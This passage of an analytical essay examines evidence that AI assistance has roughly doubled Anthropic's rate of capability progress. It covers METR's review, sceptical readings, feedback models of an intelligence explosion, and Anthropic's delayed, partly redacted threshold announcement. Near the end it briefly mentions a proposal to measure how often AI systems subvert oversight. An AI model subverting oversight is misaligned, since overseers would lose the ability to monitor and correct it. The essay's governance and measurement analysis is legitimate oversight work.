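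Next she separates researchers' labour from the computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour has increased faster than before, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so productivity has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that the necessary gain after several months is about tenfold, which she notes is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees report.

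Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because a team's useful output grows more slowly than its size.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate of the acceleration. The table applies her first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that software previously supplied half of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

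| Overall acceleration | Software progress | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

METR's range of estimates is consistent with anything from a small gain to one larger than the employees' twelvefold figure, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it appears.

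Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound, because better AI would speed up researchers further, and they would then produce better AI sooner. If this continues, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A rough calculation shows how such a short period can arise. At the old pace, 29 index points took about two years, and the latest 29 took one. If the next 29 take six months, the following 29 three months and so on, the total never exceeds twelve months, however many points superintelligence requires. Solomonoff's example of researchers who run on the computers they improve follows the same series. The halving can continue only if AI's contribution keeps rising, no bottleneck appears, and each new generation of models takes less time to build than the last, even though training runs currently take months.

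METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The assessment surprised some well-informed forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Sceptical readings

Perhaps the strongest reason for doubt is that a similar acceleration has happened before. According to Epoch AI, the growth rate of the best score on the public index rose by about 90% in April 2024, almost exactly the size of METR's estimate. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

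In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 acceleration of the leading models almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic's speedup could simply be the result of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

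METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. As Cotra explains, METR claims that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued. The public index cannot test this claim, because a steady slope looks the same whether or not its cause has changed. METR's reasons for the claim are in the redacted part.

The 2024 case also shows that a doubled rate need not lead to further doublings. OpenAI's faster trend remained roughly straight after the change. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that a one-time jump and a faster straight-line trend for reasoning models gave the best overall fit to three measures of capability. Several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted individual measures well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

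Industry-wide progress at the frontier will appear to accelerate if a company that was already improving faster takes the lead. Todd gives a comparable example with revenue. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. It would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

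Model size may explain part of the jump at Mythos. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models, larger than Anthropic's previous ones. If its training compute was unusually high, progress could return to a slower pace with later models. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given METR's analysis of training compute and the strong results from later internal models.

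Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress sped up but disputes how much of the speedup is due to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He estimates that if Anthropic did this in proportion to the productivity gain, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

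Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If labour and experiments grow by the same extra factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The same assumption undermines Cotra's second step. If experiments grow in line with labour, tripling software progress requires only a threefold gain in labour, compared with ninefold if labour grows alone.

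Tadepalli's distinction is the right one for asking whether acceleration is self-sustaining, because that question holds outside inputs constant. AI may have caused the extra spending by making experiments more worthwhile, but that feedback loop would depend on buying more chips, and progress would slow if the purchases stopped. Tadepalli's estimate still assumes that Anthropic increased its experimental computing power in proportion, which is supported mainly by the company's incentives.

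### What a doubled rate can rule out

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if more labour caused most of the acceleration, this is evidence against the most severe computing bottlenecks. If bottlenecks were that severe, extra labour should have made little difference without faster growth in computing power for experiments.

If AI labour alone has made software improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the elasticity of substitution, σ, in the research formula cannot be 0.5, because research input could then never more than double. With σ at 0.67 and constant computing power, ten times the labour raises research input 2.3-fold, and a hundred times the labour raises it 3.3-fold. A threefold increase is then possible, but research input would soon approach its fourfold limit. Davidson therefore still considers it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later. If Tadepalli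 is right that computing power for experiments also grew, even σ = 0.5 remains possible.

A doubled rate also rules out the simplest chemical analogy, quadratic autocatalysis, in which the relative growth rate can only fall while conditions stay constant. If the index tracks the logarithm of AI efficiency, a steeper line means the relative growth rate has risen. Either the feedback is stronger than in the quadratic law, or something outside the reaction has changed, as when a chemist warms the flask. More chips for experiments or a new training method would be such a change.

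The evidence is much less informative about the feedback exponent p. Under a fixed power law, the relative growth rate doubles when efficiency has risen by a factor of

2^(1/(p − 1))

Efficiency must rise fourfold for its growth rate to double at p = 1.5, about a hundredfold at p = 1.15, and a millionfold at p = 1.05, the value implied by Davidson and Houlden's medians. If efficiency used to grow threefold to tenfold a year, twice that rate would be 9-fold to 100-fold a year. A law with p = 1.05 could not have doubled the rate so quickly.

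This does not show that p will be higher than 1.05 after AI takes over all the research. While people are handing over work to AI, research speeds up because AI's share of the labour is rising, and that source of growth ends when the share reaches 100%. Growth could therefore slow after the handover even if the gain during it was large.

Davidson draws a similar distinction. He now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He adds that even sceptics who deny AI's role in the faster progress should raise their estimates of the returns to research, because progress would then have sped up without much more effort. That follows only if the higher returns last. If reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost, good returns in 2026 would be weak evidence about returns in 2028.

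### One-time and compounding gains

A temporary acceleration, a lasting one and a compounding one can all fit the same first year of data. The table compares three paths that each gain 29 index points between October 2025 and October 2026. On the temporary path, growth then returns to about 15 points a year. On the steady path, it stays at 29. On the compounding path, growth speeds up continuously, so each further 29 points take half as long as the previous 29.

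| Months after October 2025 | Temporary | Steady | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 12 |
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 15 | 33 | 36 | 41 |
| 18 | 37 | 44 | 58 |
| 21 | 40 | 51 | 87 |

In the first year, the compounding path stays within about 2.5 points of the other two. Epoch AI's range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, was almost 7 points wide (151.5 to 158.4). With only a handful of models a year, an observer in October 2026 could hardly have distinguished the paths from the index alone.

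Three months later, the compounding path would be 5 points above the steady one, still less than the width of that range. By April 2027 the gap would be 14 points, which should be large enough to confirm with several models' scores. Anthropic would by then be making progress almost three times as fast on the compounding path as on the steady one.

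## Did companies' warning thresholds work in advance?

Companies can measure models that outsiders haven't seen, so they should notice an acceleration first. Anthropic set a threshold for acceleration and announced in November 2026 that it had reached that threshold, citing forecasts of future models. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, which would make the announcement about four months late.

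### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

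- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

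Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress starts from a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of efficiency gains in one. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

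The July version also specified, as earlier versions had not, that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose the easier improvements had run out, so that Anthropic's capability index would rise by only 7.5 points a year without AI, and AI restored the old pace of 15. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown could keep cancelling the gains from AI, so the pace might never rise.

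In Burtsev's model, a constant pace with constant outside inputs means a reproduction number of about 1. The third condition is therefore about the strength of the feedback rather than speed, which the first condition covers. Anthropic has not specified how to measure the third condition. It says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

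METR's phrase "early warning threshold" seems to mean the doubling test itself, because Anthropic's current policy has no separate, lower threshold for acceleration. The policy says only that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. The March 2025 version did have a lower threshold, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research.

### The sequence in 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

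METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. METR recommended reporting more leading indicators, which change before the overall rate of progress does. In April, Anthropic had already seen Claude Mythos Preview exceed the previous trend, but had attributed the gain to causes other than AI-accelerated research.

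Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report covered February to July, and Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. One reason was that models had saturated its best tests, meaning they scored so highly that the tests no longer registered improvements (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

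Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe the risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus with the company's safety documents. The table combines those findings with the outside judgements.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement on the doubling threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration is below twofold |
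| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra's essay | Apparently already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

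Zinner points out that the last two entries can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

Anthropic also warned in the first version of the prospectus, dated 26 October, that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors reading a legal document learned of it before people following the company's safety publications.

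Reaching the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause. The company plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and complete logs of critical development work, which AI would search for problems. It promises to delay development as needed only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It says it may also consider pausing in other cases.

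### Noise

Much of the disagreement about July is about a very small difference. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in Anthropic's private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

METR's later estimate for October varied widely with the method of analysis, so this kind of measurement cannot establish whether Anthropic crossed a threshold of exactly 2 in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls the crossing plausible but not certain, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic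 had not crossed the threshold by then.

New data can also change the estimate faster than the real pace changes. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before his November essay, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. By November, with recent internal models included, the estimate was 1.9. A year-long trend can hardly have sped up that much in six weeks, so part of the rise was probably earlier acceleration that the new data revealed.

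The threshold of twice the old pace is a convention, like the ones chemists use to mark the end of a slow phase. Nothing in AI research has to change when progress goes from 1.97 times the old pace to 2. A threshold of 1.5 would have left more room for error but also raised more false alarms.

### Definitions

The definition leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe, and then judge whether automation is a plausible cause. In August it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, although it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. On that view, the present pace has partly different causes from the original speedup, so the first two conditions may be met at different times.

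Cotra read the same policy alongside METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. METR's findings reasonably support that conclusion for the first two conditions. There is weaker evidence for the third condition, that the trend is likely to lead to more acceleration, because the data would also fit a faster but steady pace.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. It has published reasons for the changes, and the July change closed a gap. But frequent revisions make a threshold hard to test, because an outsider can't tell whether the company would have passed or failed under the previous wording.

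The most useful part of the definition is that it counts expected progress, which allowed Anthropic to announce a crossing without waiting for a full year of faster results. Counting it also makes the announcement harder to check, because the evidence that Anthropic did not let METR discuss publicly included forecasts of future models' results. The prospectus does not identify the models or give dates or an expected size for the acceleration.

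### Secrecy

In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". That was true of METR's figure of 1.97, but it would also have been true of 1.1, so readers could not tell how close the company was to its own threshold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

Secrecy therefore explains the clearest failure of visibility in this case. Anthropic had the relevant figures by August, but METR's review did not appear until 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July cut-off. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen by about 9 points in that time.

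Anthropic requires an outside review when its models have crossed the threshold for automated research and it has also redacted information that outsiders would need to judge its conclusions. This is circular, because the review is meant to check Anthropic's judgement about the threshold but becomes mandatory only after Anthropic judges that the threshold has been crossed. METR did its review before Anthropic had announced a crossing, so in 2026 the company went further than the rule required.

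Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially independent trustees help oversee the company, has been able to request a review whether or not a threshold has been crossed. The Next Web reported after the August publication that the trust had not done so. Anthropic also shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is misleading. Until July, Anthropic had committed in its policy to share them with all staff with regular clearance.

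### Why a speed threshold comes late

Even with perfect data and full disclosure, a threshold based on past research speed would trigger later than one based on the strength of the feedback. Research starts to speed up when the reproduction number passes 1, but its speed doubles only after many small increases.

Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and each point makes further research 4% harder. Suppose also that staff and chips stay constant and that improvements in AI help research immediately. If each point also makes research 6% more productive, the reproduction number is 6/4, or 1.5. The pace then increases by about 2% per point, so it doubles after about 35 points (ln(2)/0.02).

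An annual measurement adds further delay because it averages the latest months with earlier, slower ones. Months in the next table are counted from the date when the reproduction number rises to the given value and stays there.

| Reproduction number | Months until the pace doubles | Months until one year's progress doubles | Pace by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 46 | 2.3 times |
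| 1.5 | 20 | 25 | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 3.9 times |

With stronger feedback, the alarm comes sooner after the crossing, but progress is further above the threshold by then. At a reproduction number of 2, a company that waited for a year's worth of doubled progress would already be progressing almost four times as fast as before.

Training and testing cause another delay. As Zinner notes, by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind the models tested is already complete. A company can shorten this delay by scoring its internal models early, but outsiders have to wait until a model is released or reviewed.

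OpenAI drew a similar distinction in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which defined the critical level of AI self-improvement by either of two indicators. The leading indicator was a superhuman AI research scientist, and the lagging indicator was a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the table's second row, a fivefold pace would come after 32 months, a year later than a twofold pace. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also includes a level at which AI has substantially accelerated AI development compared with historical rates.

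A threshold on feedback strength would also have problems. In Burtsev's scenario with a gain of 3, crossing a reproduction number of 1 makes almost no difference, so the alarm would be premature or wrong. The reproduction number is also a ratio of two quantities that are hard to measure. If the productivity gain is between 4% and 8% per point and the hardening is between 2% and 6%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 4.

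A company could also trigger a threshold based only on speed without any self-sustaining acceleration. For example, a new training method might double its pace while the reproduction number stayed below 1. This is why Anthropic's second and third conditions matter.

### What companies could publish

Anthropic already collects much of the necessary data. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists internal benchmark scores, training compute by type of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Other leading developers presumably have similar data.

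The simplest improvement would be to replace "less than a factor of 2" with an estimate and a range. Companies could also explain how they calculated the baseline, and publish growth in staff and computing power for experiments as ratios. Those ratios would help settle Tadepalli's objection that extra experiments explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR also recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys, which would be more informative.

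Alan Chan and colleagues propose a broader set of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). One is capital's share of research spending, which should rise as companies pay for computing instead of labour. They also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert oversight. Capital's share and researchers' use of time could change well before benchmark trends do, although a company might also spend more on computing because chips had become scarce.

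Burtsev's formula requires three further measurements. A company could estimate the gain from better AI by randomly assigning some projects to an older model and comparing the results. It could estimate the share of AI-generated ideas that survive by tracking them through testing and into the next training run. To estimate how much harder research becomes, it could repeat a fixed type of research project each year and record how much more effort the same proportional improvement took. These estimates would be imprecise at first, but a rising trend in the ratio could be informative even if its level were uncertain.

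The main argument against publishing is that it helps competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions from METR's assessment. The concern is not only commercial, because detailed disclosures that let laboratories copy each other's methods would strengthen the transfers in Burtsev's network model. Laboratories that were each below the point of self-amplification could then cross it together. Rivals could learn where to invest even from a report that one approach had no bottleneck.

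The argument is strongest for training methods, bottlenecks and forecasts, and much weaker for a single ratio describing past progress. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the 1.9 estimate and its interval in November. According to Zinner, METR's published review also contained the July figure of 1.97. A few months' delay may have made these numbers less useful to rivals, but it is hard to see how they would have helped a competitor build anything in August.

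An outside reviewer can publish a conclusion about the more sensitive evidence and describe what was left out. METR did this and included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Mowshowitz supports a stronger remedy, having the US Congress subpoena the full report. Lawmakers could then examine the evidence without Anthropic having to give it to its competitors.
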